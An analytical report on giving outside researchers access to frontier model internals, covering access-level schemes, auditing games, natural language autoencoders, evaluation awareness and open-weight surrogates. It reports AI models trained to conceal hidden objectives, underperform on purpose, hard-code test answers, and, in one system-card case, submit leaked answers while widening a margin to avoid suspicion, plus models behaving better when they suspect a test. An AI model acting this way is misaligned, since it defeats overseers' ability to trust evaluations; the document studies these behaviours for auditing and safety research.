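Another category, "outside-the-box" access, covers documentation, code, training data and the results of internal tests. Users of an internals API need a little of this too, because they have to know how many layers the model has and at which point in a layer the service reads activations.

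Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, separate access to the model from information about it and from the time evaluators have. They then combine the three into access levels:

| Level | Model access | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Prompts and outputs, including the model's reasoning; versions without safety training; safety filters on or off | Minimal, such as the system prompt | At least 20 business days |
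| AL2 | Also fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, choice of sampling algorithm, log probabilities, responses of the safety filters | Substantial, such as how the developer ran its own tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | Also full access to activations, gradients and logits; fine-tuning with the evaluator's own loss function; full access to the filters | Comprehensive, such as a breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days |

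Treating time separately makes sense for internals, because Charnock and colleagues expect the more experimental white-box methods to take longer than the 20 days. However, their placement of activations is inconsistent. In their overview of model access, they class observing neuron activations as grey-box, but activations first appear at AL3, as part of full access, rather than at AL2, the grey-box level.

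Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as white-box access, whereas Charnock and colleagues put it at AL2 unless the evaluator supplies the loss function. An evaluator at AL2 could therefore fine-tune the model but not read its activations. AL2 is meant to match the current state of the art, and companies had already offered fine-tuning and log probabilities. Charnock and colleagues believed that no external evaluator had yet tried white-box access on a closed model. The levels therefore reflect what developers were used to providing, which is a poor guide to how much each operation exposes.

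Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) adopt these levels in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* but assign different access to them. They wrote the paper for a taskforce at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, with support from Google and contributions from 39 experts. Like Bucknall and Trager, they separate reading internals from writing to them. AL2 gives read access to selected activations, and AL3 to the full internal state. The only write access at AL2 is fine-tuning, so changing activations requires the full write access of AL3.

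| Scheme | Reading selected activations | Changing activations, as in steering | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bucknall and Trager | Separate item | Separate item | Separate item, for weights |
| Casper and colleagues | Grey-box by definition, but not in their table | De facto white-box | De facto white-box |
| Charnock and colleagues | Grey-box in the overview, AL3 in the levels | AL3 | AL3 |
| Hurel and colleagues | AL2 | AL3 | AL3 |

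Putting steering at a higher access level than fine-tuning is hard to justify on technical grounds. Fine-tuning affects every later prompt to that copy of the model, whereas a steering vector affects only the run in which the server adds it. A developer could make fine-tuning safer by screening the training data, but Charnock and colleagues specify unfiltered fine-tuning at AL2.

These differences would matter in any agreement that used the labels. A developer who promised grey-box access could supply only log probabilities and claim to have kept the promise, but a researcher who had planned to train probes would have no activations to train them on. A developer willing to expose one layer for reading and steering, without gradients, would offer more than AL2 but much less than AL3. If that offer is labelled AL3 because no closer label exists, the developer's security team may assess it as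 if it included gradients and the rest of AL3.

The RUSI taskforce also proposes an Access–Risk Matrix, which rates the severity of seven categories of security risk, such as model theft and stolen credentials, for each type of access. The matrix is a better basis for decisions than a single scale. Hurel and colleagues note that even ordinary queries carry some risk, since a competitor can train a copy of a model on its outputs. For an internals API, the most useful part of the matrix is the separation of read and write access, because a developer can then judge a request to read activations without also considering the risks of changing them. But the term "selected activations" doesn't specify a quantity, so it could cover one vector or a billion.

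### Levels of confidence

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) use similar labels in *Frontier AI Auditing*, but their AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, grade how much confidence an audit of a company deserves. At AAL-1, which they call the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. AAL-2 is a near-term goal for the leading developers, while AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't yet feasible.

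Auditors would receive more access to non-public information, including model internals, at higher audit levels. But AL3 access alone doesn't make an audit AAL-3. An auditor might be able to read every activation through an API but still have to take the company's word for which model is running. More activations wouldn't remove that doubt, although a secure enclave might. Whoever specifies an audit interface therefore has to decide what it should prove about the model as well as what data it should return.

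### What the EU Code asks for

The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose what the law calls systemic risk. Companies that sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, commit to a particular way of meeting those duties. Appendix 3.4 of the Code lists resources for evaluation teams, which for a developer's own evaluators include activations, gradients and logits.

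It is less clear how much of this outside evaluators should get. According to Hurel and colleagues, signatories must give evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources", including access to internal components where appropriate. Charnock and colleagues think signatories probably have to offer only black-box access before release, along with the model's reasoning and versions with few safety measures. They think signatories may add access to activations to reduce the risk that evaluators miss a capability or fail to notice a model underperforming on purpose.

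Charnock and colleagues explain that the Code allows three standards for what counts as "appropriate", which are best practice, the state of the art, and more innovative methods. They match these to AL1, AL2 and AL3. Best practice means what model providers generally accept as the best way to assess and reduce systemic risk. As long as providers withhold activations, a developer can argue that best practice doesn't include access to them. That argument may not be enough, since Charnock and colleagues add that following best practice doesn't guarantee compliance.

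Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. For the evaluation, it can request access to the model "through APIs or further appropriate technical means", including source code. The article doesn't specify which operations the APIs should support.

Neither route is meant for open-ended research. A scientist studying how a model adds two numbers, for example, isn't evaluating systemic risk, so they would still need the developer to grant access voluntarily.

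### From a level to a specification

None of these schemes is precise enough to build an API from. Bucknall and Trager's list is the best starting point, because a developer can accept or refuse most of its items one at a time. With its gradient entry corrected, the list covers the main operations in attribution patching and steering. The black, grey and white labels are adequate only for reporting roughly how much access an evaluator had.

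Quantity is the largest gap. Reading 500 million activations to train an SAE produces 100,000 times as much data as reading 5,000 to fit a probe. Both count as reading activations in every scheme that lists the operation, yet they differ greatly in cost and in what they could reveal about the weights. A usable entry would have to look more like this:

```
operation:   read activation
place:       residual stream, after layer 20, 40 or 60
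tokens:      last token of each prompt
quantity:    up to 100,000 activations per project
returned as: 8,192 numbers, 2 bytes each
version:     fixed for 12 months
```

At the full quota, this researcher would download about 1.6 GB, which is plenty for probes and steering vectors but far too little for a large SAE. An entry for steering would need to list the permitted layers and a maximum strength, and an entry for gradients would need to specify which output to differentiate and with respect to which activations.

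Labelled features need their own entries, but neither Bucknall and Trager's list nor the later access levels mention them. If a researcher asks the server to set the Golden Gate Bridge feature to 10 times its maximum, the server changes an activation but returns only text. The RUSI scale would count this as writing to internals and require AL3, which also includes the weights, even though the researcher would see less of the model's internals than someone with log probabilities at AL2.

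## What do internals reveal that outputs do not?

Accepting a specification like the one above means extra work and some risk for a developer, so the case for it depends on whether researchers can learn things from activations that they couldn't learn from text. Most of the evidence comes from auditing games, in which researchers train a secret into a model and count how often investigators who don't know the secret find it with different tools. Because the researchers planted the secret, they can check the investigators' answers, which nobody can do for an ordinary model. But a planted secret may be easier or harder to find than a problem that arose on its own.

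### A hidden objective

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran such a game with four teams in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. The target was a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that does whatever it expects a reward model, the model that grades answers during training, to score highly. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe how it was trained in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. The model first trained on text that included made-up documents about a fictitious Oxford study, which listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. Further training then taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal that it was doing so. Chocolate in an omelette recipe is easy to notice, but it is hard to find the one motive behind all the model's odd outputs.

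*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the model's hidden objective. Those three had the model's weights and its training data, while the team that failed could only send prompts. Access to either the weights or the training data could therefore explain the difference. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that success in the earlier work on this model depended crucially on the training data.

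A follow-up by Bricken and colleagues (2025), which replaced the human teams with AI agents and gave them an SAE, supports the same conclusion. The agents could succeed when the SAE had trained on the same data as the model, including the made-up documents, but failed when it had trained on other text. The SAE may have helped mainly by letting the agents search for incriminating documents. A provider's general-purpose dictionary of labelled features may therefore contain nothing about a problem that was rare in the SAE's training data.

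### Secrets that a model denies knowing

*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd et al., 2025) compares more techniques on three simpler secrets. One model gives hints about a secret word but never writes it. Another follows an encoded instruction hidden in its prompt but won't reveal it. The third answers as if it knows the user's gender but denies knowing it. In each trial, a small language model acts as the auditor and guesses the secret from one exchange with the altered model, plus whatever the technique being tested adds.

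The most effective techniques did not need access to the model's internals. In a prefill attack, the researcher writes the beginning of the model's answer, such as "My secret is:", and lets the model continue. A variant has the model write the user's next message, because the secrecy training applied mostly to the assistant's side of the conversation. These attacks succeeded over 90% of the time for the hidden instruction and the user's gender when the prompt asked for the secret directly. The logit lens and SAEs also helped the auditor in these two settings, but less, and almost no technique worked for the secret word.

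Part of the gap depends on when the activations are collected. A model that refuses to answer doesn't have to compute the secret, so its activations may not contain it. On ordinary prompts, where the model has to use the secret to reply, the white-box tools raised the auditor's success in most settings. The same tools didn't help when applied to the original model, before the secret was trained in, except for a weak signal for the encoded instruction, which the original model could already partly decode. A researcher with a limited quota of activations should therefore collect them while the model is using the information rather than refusing to discuss it.

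The white-box tools looked better in an earlier draft. The team had trained the secret-word and user-gender models almost entirely on data about their secrets, which left unusually strong traces in the activations. For the revised version, they added ten times as many unrelated conversations to the training data, and the tools' advantage on the secret word disappeared. Any test of white-box methods on a narrowly fine-tuned model could have the same flaw.

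The "black-box" methods here include having the model complete the user's turn, which Cywiński and colleagues note goes beyond standard API access. A developer could allow this, along with prefilling and plain text completion, without exposing any activations. Researchers negotiating for access may want to ask for these three first.

### Fifty-six altered models

A ranking of techniques based on only three kinds of secret might depend on which models were tested. Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger set by training 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or quietly favouring Russia in policy discussions, into Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They taught each behaviour through either example conversations or documents describing it, and then trained the models not to confess, using either a stronger or a weaker method. This gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

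An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and submitted up to ten guesses in each run. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, writing the user's turn or raw text completion, used directly | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |
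| Prefilling, with a helper model writing many varied prompts | 51.6% |
| Writing the user's turn, with the helper | 53.2% |
| Raw text completion, with the helper | 58.0% |

White-box tools helped only on models that had learned the behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession. On these models, the five white-box tools averaged 46.9%, against 40.2% with chat alone, but text completion with the helper reached 86.6%. On models that had learned the behaviour from conversations and had the same weaker training against confession, white-box tools made almost no difference. On models with the stronger training against confession, they did 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points worse than chat alone. Steering towards honesty hurt because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, so the agent wasted effort on false leads.

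Some individual effects were much larger than these averages. One model had learned scepticism towards laws on AI from documents. The agent found this behaviour in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight with an SAE. The SAE showed features for AI governance and criticism of government, which gave the agent topics to ask about. Another white-box tool, an activation oracle (a language model trained to answer questions about activations), raised the count to 14. Two of the black-box tools with a helper reached 15. None of the white-box tools revealed another behaviour, praising the work of Anthropic's researchers but treating everyone else normally. The model revealed it when it had to write users' messages and invented users who worked at Anthropic.

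Some of the weakness lies with the agent. For a model that cheats on programming tests by hard-coding the expected answers, the SAE showed features about the format of competitive programming problems. The agent missed the connection and kept asking general questions about puzzles. A human expert or a stronger agent might have made the connection, so the benchmark results may understate how much information the activations contain. The white-box tools also needed several rounds of filtering before their output was usable. An API that returned raw feature values would leave that filtering to each user.

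Black-box methods do well partly because many test models mention their planted biases. *How to train your model organism* (2026) finds a strong correlation (0.79) between how often a model mentions its bias in words and how often an agent finds that bias without internals. If a model never mentioned its bias, the bias would be harder to detect without internals, and the model would be a fairer test of whether internals are necessary.

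### Hidden abilities

Evaluators also want to know what a model can do but doesn't. To study this, researchers train password-locked models, which perform a task well only when the prompt contains a password. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) found that fine-tuning on a small number of good demonstrations often recovered the hidden ability without the password. When researchers had no demonstrations but could judge the model's answers, reinforcement learning often worked too, though less reliably.

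In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter and colleagues (2025) compared fine-tuning, prompting and activation steering as ways to recover abilities hidden in altered models, and introduced a type of altered model that better resists these techniques. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden ability but steering did not. On a programming task, only fine-tuning worked on the more resistant models. The researchers recommend fine-tuning whenever an evaluator has access to it. For recovering hidden abilities, the evidence supports broader fine-tuning rights but gives little support for a steering service.

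Outputs alone don't always reveal a problem. In another auditing game, by Taylor and colleagues (2025), some models underperformed on purpose, and according to Sheshadri and colleagues, black-box access was not enough to identify them. They also cite Minder and colleagues (2025), whose agent compared a model's activations before and after fine-tuning. It inferred the subject of the training data much more accurately than agents that relied on prompting. The same work shows that narrow fine-tuning leaves easily readable traces, so the method could do worse on a model whose faults emerged from ordinary training.

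### Natural language autoencoders

The tools so far return tokens, feature labels or steered text. In May 2026, Anthropic published a method that describes an activation in sentences. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models. The verbaliser receives one activation h and writes a text z of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor sees only that text and tries to rebuild the activation:

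```
z    = verbaliser(h)
h'   = reconstructor(z)
loss = ||h − h'||²
```

If the text leaves out something important, the reconstructor can't restore it and the loss is large. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues start both models as copies of the model under study, cutting the reconstructor off at the layer whose activations it rebuilds. They first fine-tune both on summaries of text written by Claude Opus 4.5, since otherwise the verbaliser writes nonsense. Then they train the two together. The reconstructor learns to reduce the loss directly, and the verbaliser learns by reinforcement, with higher rewards for texts that lead to better reconstructions.

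The score is the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 minus the loss divided by the average squared distance of activations from their mean. If that distance is 0.5 and the loss is 0.15, the score is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. The NLAs for Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This training rewards good reconstruction whether or not the text is true, so in principle the two models could develop a private code that looks like English. To check, the team paraphrased the texts, shuffled their points and translated them into French, and reconstruction got only slightly worse. They also tested whether the descriptions relate to the model's behaviour. In one experiment, the system prompt showed Claude Opus 4.6 that even numbers earn a reward, and the user asked for an odd number. The model almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward, although the NLA's text did. The researchers changed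 "reward" to "penalty" in that text, reconstructed activations from both versions, and added the difference to the model's activation at a single token. This produced odd answers much more often than adding a random vector did. The behaviour was fragile, however, and the team couldn't reproduce it on Anthropic's public API.

Individual statements in NLA texts are often false. For a poem about a rabbit, an NLA produced a text that described the poem as containing the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which it didn't. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports that claims about the input are accurate about 64% of the time for general themes and 24% for specific details. Claims that recur over several neighbouring tokens are more reliable. Researchers can check statements about the input against the input, but they have no such check for statements about what the model is "thinking".

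### The auditing test

In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigate the model with the hidden objective. The agent's tools included a natural language autoencoder (NLA) and a sparse autoencoder, both trained on general text without the made-up documents. Its success rate was 12% to 15% with an NLA and no access to the training data. Without an NLA, the rate was below 3%, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, then read the NLA's description of that answer, which mentioned known biases in reward models.

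This is the best result for internals in any of the auditing games, because the agent didn't need the incriminating documents. The agent still failed in at least 85% of runs, and the scoring somewhat favours the NLA. To win, a report has to show that the model knows its habits exploit documented errors in reward models. The researchers extended an earlier scoring rule to credit evidence of this from the model's internals, and an agent limited to conversation cannot collect such evidence. NLAs did not significantly improve results on the simpler task of listing the model's odd habits. When the agent could search the text from the first stage of training, it found the made-up documents almost at once, and the NLA added nothing.

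Success also depended on the layer. NLAs trained just before the middle of the model mentioned reward models, while those trained two-thirds of the way through mentioned only particular biases. An interface limited to the later layer would have shown these biases but not their cause.

Outsiders need only read access at one layer to use an NLA on a closed model, but building one is a further obstacle. The team built theirs from copies of the target model, which only the developer has. In the auditing test, those copies already contained some implicit knowledge of the fictitious study, and no one knows whether a verbaliser built from a different, open-weight model would have found the objective. The developer could instead run the NLA itself and return the text. The main stage of training an NLA for Google's Gemma-3-27B took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors.

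### Cases from unaltered models

Anthropic has also used NLAs on commercial models before release. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The NLA's descriptions of its activations referred to Russian long before the first Russian word appeared in the output, as if the model had classified the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to search the training data for examples with a translated question and an untranslated answer. They found some, which provided the final evidence.

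Internals can also help to separate an accident from a deliberate act. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model from 2026, describes a task in which the model was told not to read certain database records. It ran a search that was too broad and saw the answer. No worrying features were active while it wrote the search, which suggests a mistake. Once the answer appeared, features for cheating and privileged information became strongly active. The model then submitted the leaked number and widened the margin of error to avoid suspicion. The evidence that the search was innocent came from the activations, while the model's written reasoning already showed the attempt to avoid suspicion, since it considered how precise it could look without being implausible.

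### Does the model suspect a test?

If a model behaves well because it has recognised a test, the result is weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. A model's written reasoning sometimes includes the suspicion that it is being tested, which anyone with access to the text can read. Developers have begun to search the activations for suspicions that don't appear in the text.

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran simulated conversations and removed those in which the scenario mentioned testing. It applied the verbaliser at the start of each of the model's turns, and another model judged whether the description referred to an evaluation. The model showed no sign of awareness of being evaluated, spoken or unspoken, in 83.0% of turns, and 9.4% were ambiguous. The remaining 7.6% showed awareness, which the model mostly left unspoken. In about 2,700 turns from real internal programming work, the method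 flagged seven, or 0.3%. In one flagged test, the model refused to help buy weapons-grade uranium. Its reasoning discussed nuclear proliferation, but the verbaliser's description referred to a safety evaluation.

Anthropic also tried a second white-box method, a probe built from prompts that did and didn't mention a test. Its readings were noisy and only weakly correlated with the verbaliser's. When both methods flag the same conversation, the evidence is fairly good, but the 7.6% figure comes from only one method.

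Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied NLAs to 16 evaluations of Claude Opus 4.6. They sampled 50 random tokens from each response and marked the response as aware if the NLA description of any sampled token referred to a test. On ten evaluations, more than 5% of responses were marked as aware, and in seven of these no output mentioned a test. Anthropic reports a rate of 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and less than 1% for ordinary conversations with users.

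The measure is very sensitive because it counts a response as aware if any one of 50 descriptions is flagged. If the method wrongly flagged one description in a thousand, independently each time, it would mark about 5% of responses as aware (1 − 0.999^50). The comparison with ordinary conversations suggests that errors are less common than that, at least there. The method can also miss awareness. In a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, reading the text worked better because the model expressed suspicion more often than the NLA detected it, since 50 tokens are a small part of a long response.

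Two further checks support the measure. Rewriting test prompts to look more realistic lowered the measured awareness or left it unchanged, and steering the model towards or away from the idea of being tested moved it in the expected direction. The team uses the percentages to compare tests, not to estimate how strongly the model believes it is being tested. They say that asking the model whether the conversation came from a test might also work, but they prefer NLAs because a model could answer dishonestly, or work out the answer only when asked.

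Later models seem to recognise tests more often. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 describes the rates as significant and reports that the model doesn't always express its awareness. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, cites a figure of 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, against 32% to 36% for three earlier models. For these figures, an investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript, and a judge decides whether the awareness shaped something the model did. The figures can't be compared with the 7.6% for Mythos Preview, because they count whole transcripts and come from a different procedure.

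Researchers can sometimes detect a model's awareness of being tested from its written reasoning, without access to its activations. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that OpenAI compared six of its models in a safety test and in similar real programming work. In 57% to 84% of test cases and 5% to 24% of real ones, the models wrote in their reasoning that they were being tested. They also did worse in the test than in real use, by 10 to 37 percentage points. Their test results depended on which test they thought they were taking. They succeeded 61% of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, and 23% when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions.

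### Suppressing the suspicion

When researchers find that a model suspects it is being tested, they can use steering to check whether the suspicion changes its behaviour, by weakening the suspicion and running the test again. Anthropic did this with an early version of Mythos Preview. It computed three contrastive vectors, for recognising a test, for being monitored, and for behaving differently when observed, and subtracted each one at every layer during the audits. The steering strength was a tenth of the typical length of an activation in the middle layer, about the highest strength possible before the model's outputs became strange. Anthropic used random vectors as a control.

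When steering suppressed its awareness of being tested, the model mentioned tests less often and behaved somewhat worse. The largest change was that it cooperated more with people trying to misuse it. Deception rose slightly, but no conversation scored above 4 out of 10 for it. The steered model still misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without steering. The ordinary audits therefore probably made this model look a little safer than it was.

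The increase in misuse may have another explanation. Anthropic found a similar effect in Opus 4.6, and a passage from that model's card, quoted by thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*, suggests that wondering about a test may be part of how the model recognises harmful requests. If so, suppressing the vector would disable a defence that also operates in real use, and the audits wouldn't be misleading. One could distinguish the two explanations by applying the same steering to realistic misuse attempts that the model shows no sign of taking for a test. If the model became just as cooperative there, the vector would do more than represent a suspicion of tests.

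Some of this is possible with text alone. The Decoder reports on a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a British organisation that evaluates models, in which removing mentions of testing from a model's reasoning led to more covert misbehaviour and adding them led to less. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an even simpler test, which added one line to a programming task saying that it belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rates were 57% and 53%. The result, which peralice calls tentative, comes from a single artificial task. Still, the test measures an effect on behaviour, and cheema criticises Anthropic for leaving such a measurement out of its card for Mythos 5.2.

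Researchers can edit out a model's suspicion that it is being tested only when the suspicion appears in text, and adding a line can only strengthen it. To weaken a suspicion that the model never expresses, they have to change the activations or make the whole test more realistic. This is the clearest case for internal access so far, but only developers have made it on frontier models, and they used their own models as judges. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* warns that evaluators from the same family as the model under test may agree because they share its assumptions, and argues that the card underestimates the model's awareness of being tested.

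Anthropic has released NLA code and trained NLAs for open-weight models, so outsiders can check the method on those models, but they can't check the figures for Claude. The suppression experiment requires reading and changing the residual stream at every layer, but not an NLA or gradients. Apollo has asked developers for roughly this kind of steerable endpoint. The three sets of vectors would take up about 4 MB for the 80-layer model used for the data volumes above.

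## Can open-weight models stand in for closed ones?

Outsiders can try Anthropic's methods on open-weight models, so a developer might ask why they need access to closed ones too. A researcher who downloads a model can perform all six access operations without a quota or anyone's approval. The downloaded weights never change, so other people can repeat the experiment years later. Sheshadri and colleagues needed no special access to train their 56 altered versions of Llama 3.3 70B. If researchers can answer the same questions with open models, developers have little reason to offer an internals API.

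This argument holds only if open models are about as capable as closed ones and work in much the same way inside. The second condition is harder to establish.

### How far behind are open models?

Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026, it estimated that the best open-weight models had been four months behind the best closed ones on average since January. The gap was 8 points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its earlier estimate was three months and 7 points. The lag is longer for some skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at 6 to 7 months for cyber capabilities in October 2026, and about 7 months for reasoning about photographs of half-built furniture.

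A delay of a few months hardly matters to someone developing an interpretability method. It matters more to an evaluator who must judge a new closed model before its release, when there may be no open model with the same abilities.

The index measures only what models can do. Kimi K2 Thinking scores 145.60 and GPT-5 mini, a closed model, scores 145.59, but nobody could tell from these scores whether they represent a user's nationality in the same way, or whether one has a hidden objective.

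### Which models do researchers study?

Most interpretability research uses models that are far less capable than the best open-weight ones. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues recorded the largest open-weight model in each of the 184 papers they surveyed, along with its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gets 25%. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that scored below 40%, although much better open models had become available. Few studied models that scored 70% or more. The papers come from a review published in 2024, so the share may have changed since.

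Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues think engineering is part of the reason, because a researcher's code has to work with a large model spread over several machines. Their survey supports the developer's objection more than it supports an API for closed models. Researchers who work on models scoring below 40% aren't held back by secret weights, and a service that hosts large open-weight models would help them as much as an API for closed ones. Their use of small models would matter less if findings from one model reliably carried over to others.

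### Measuring a stand-in

Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, test how well they do. The team, at Meta, calls the open model the surrogate and the closed model the target. A good surrogate is one whose measurements predict the same measurements in the target. By this definition, a model can be a good surrogate for one dataset or kind of claim and a bad one for another. The team also wants tests that can tell better surrogates from worse ones and that require no more access to the target than the claim demands. They propose four:

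- **Prediction fidelity:** do the two models give the same answers with similar confidence?
- **Attribution fidelity:** do their answers change in the same way when the researcher removes part of the prompt?
- **Mechanistic fidelity:** do their internals look alike, or respond alike to the removal?
- **Cross-level fidelity:** do the surrogate's internals predict how the target's answers change?

The first two need only log probabilities, so researchers can run them on some closed models. The main dataset is BoolQ, which consists of true-or-false questions about short passages. For each prompt, the team computes:

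```
log-odds:     L = log P(true) − log P(false)
attribution:  A = L(full prompt) − L(prompt without one sentence)
```

L is the difference between two logits, so it equals z · v, where z is the final activation after rescaling and v is the "true" row of the unembedding matrix minus the "false" row. An attribution therefore measures only how far removing the sentence moved z along v, not how far it moved z in the thousands of other directions.

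Two models can agree on L and disagree on A, as in this made-up case:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| L, full prompt | 4 | 4 |
| L, without sentence 1 | 1 | 4 |
| L, without sentence 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Attributions of the two sentences | 3 and 0 | 0 and 3 |

Both models answer "true" with the same confidence, but the first relies on sentence 1 and the second on sentence 2. An explanation of the first model's answer would be wrong for the second.

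Chlenski and colleagues compared eleven models. They ran five themselves (Llama 3.1 8B and four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5) and used six through APIs (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and three larger Llama models). The larger Llamas' weights are public, so only three of the eleven models are closed. The team says it left out the Claude and GPT-5 families because their APIs don't return log probabilities, though OpenAI does offer them for GPT-5.4 with reasoning switched off. Without log probabilities, outsiders can't directly run even the simplest of these tests on Claude. Returning them would expose much less than an internals API and would at least let researchers check how good their surrogates are.

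### Same answer, different reasons

The team measures agreement between two models with r², the share of the variation in one model's numbers explained by a straight-line fit to the other's. The table gives the median r² over all 55 pairs of models on BoolQ.

| Prompts | Prediction | Attribution |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| Correct answer is "true" | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Correct answer is "false" | 0.41 | 0.43 |
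| Correct answer is "true", both models right | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Correct answer is "false", both models right | 0.20 | 0.51 |

The first row suggests that models agree much more on answers than on reasons, but the other rows show that this is partly because the models usually get the answer right. Among questions with the same correct answer, the two levels of agreement are much closer. When both models also answer correctly, they agree more on which sentences matter than on how confident to be.

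An attribution agreement of 0.45 is well above the chance level of 0.175, which the team measured by shuffling attributions among similar parts of different prompts. It is also far below the limit set by noise between repeated runs, which is at least 0.91. The median agreement between the five models the team ran and the six it reached through APIs was 0.40. It fell to 0.13 when the team removed single words instead of sentences. An open model may therefore show which sentence a closed model relied on, but it is a poor guide to which word.

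Another model from the same developer isn't necessarily a better guide. On a harder reasoning task, tested with ten alternatives to the original system prompt, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 agreed closely on the answers under each prompt (0.84) but hardly at all on how changing the prompt shifted those answers (0.10). This is only one pair of models, but it suggests that even if a developer published the weights of a related model, researchers could not rely on it to predict how the deployed model reacts to new instructions.

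Attention patterns were very similar across the five models the team ran, with a median of 0.90. But a surrogate's attention to a sentence was almost no help in predicting whether that sentence pushed another model towards "true" or "false" (0.002), and only weakly predicted how strongly it did so (0.20). Chlenski and colleagues call this an "access–validity inversion", because the measurement that needs more access is less informative. Attention is only one kind of internal signal, though, and researchers have long disputed its value as an explanation. The team didn't test activation patching, steering vectors or SAE features, which are the main reasons for wanting an internals API.

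### When an explanation carries over

Averages over a dataset hide large differences between prompts, so the team looked for a way to tell which prompts a surrogate explains well. For each prompt, they removed the passage's sentences one at a time from the surrogate's input and recorded the largest drop in the surrogate's support for its own answer. A large drop means the answer depends heavily on one sentence.

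When Qwen 2.5 14B was the surrogate for GPT-4o, the two models had the same most influential sentence 82% of the time on the third of prompts with the largest drops, compared with 47% on the rest. Picking a sentence at random would match 29% of the time, and picking the one that shares the most words with the question would match 63%, so much of the agreement doesn't require a model. The pattern held for all six targets, with matches of 76% to 86% on the top third. Ranking prompts by Qwen's confidence didn't help.

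A researcher can apply this rule without querying the closed model. It works mostly for "true" answers, which usually depend on something the passage states. A "false" answer often depends on what the passage leaves out, which removing a sentence can't reveal.

The rule also works badly for mistakes that Qwen doesn't make. When a target and Qwen made the same mistake, they shared the most influential sentence on 66% to 80% of the top third. When only the target was wrong, they shared it on 40% to 49%. This seriously limits the rule's use in auditing, since auditors most want to explain the errors that other models don't make. Even when the rule works, it shows only which part of the input mattered, and two models could process the same sentence through different internal steps.

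### Repeating Anthropic's feature work on Llama

Feature dictionaries need a different test, because nobody outside Anthropic can compare Claude's features with another model's. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) used Llama 3.1 8B to try to reproduce the results of Templeton and colleagues in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*. They used Llama Scope, a public collection of SAEs with about 32,000 features for each of the model's 32 layers. OpenAI's o4-mini had written the feature labels.

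The basic results held up. A feature in layer 18 labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" responded to coffee in English, German and Japanese, and responded more strongly to sentences more closely related to coffee. The model completed "My favorite drink is" with a margarita when unsteered and with coffee when the feature was turned up. Turning the feature down removed coffee from a sentence about Swedish breakfasts. Steering worked best in the middle layers. It tended to produce chaotic output in early layers and had little effect in late ones.

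Other features didn't match their labels. One in layer 29, labelled "references to coffee", responded to the letters "coff", including those in "coffin". When the researchers suppressed it and gave the model a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". A feature labelled as exposure to hazards or influential experiences also responded to exposure in photography. Another, labelled as discussions of climate change, was active on almost 97% of all tokens.

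Labels were also a poor guide to choosing between features. Layer 18 had five features about coffee. Ronge and colleagues wrote ten terms for each label, such as "WiFi" for the one about cafés, and measured all five features on all the terms. The matching feature responded most strongly in only two of the five groups of terms.

Steering could be erratic too. Turning up a tennis feature slightly changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer, and only a stronger setting produced tennis. A feature for the health effects of coffee produced coffee at strength 5, tea at 6 and broken grammar at 8. (These strengths aren't on the same scale as Anthropic's.)

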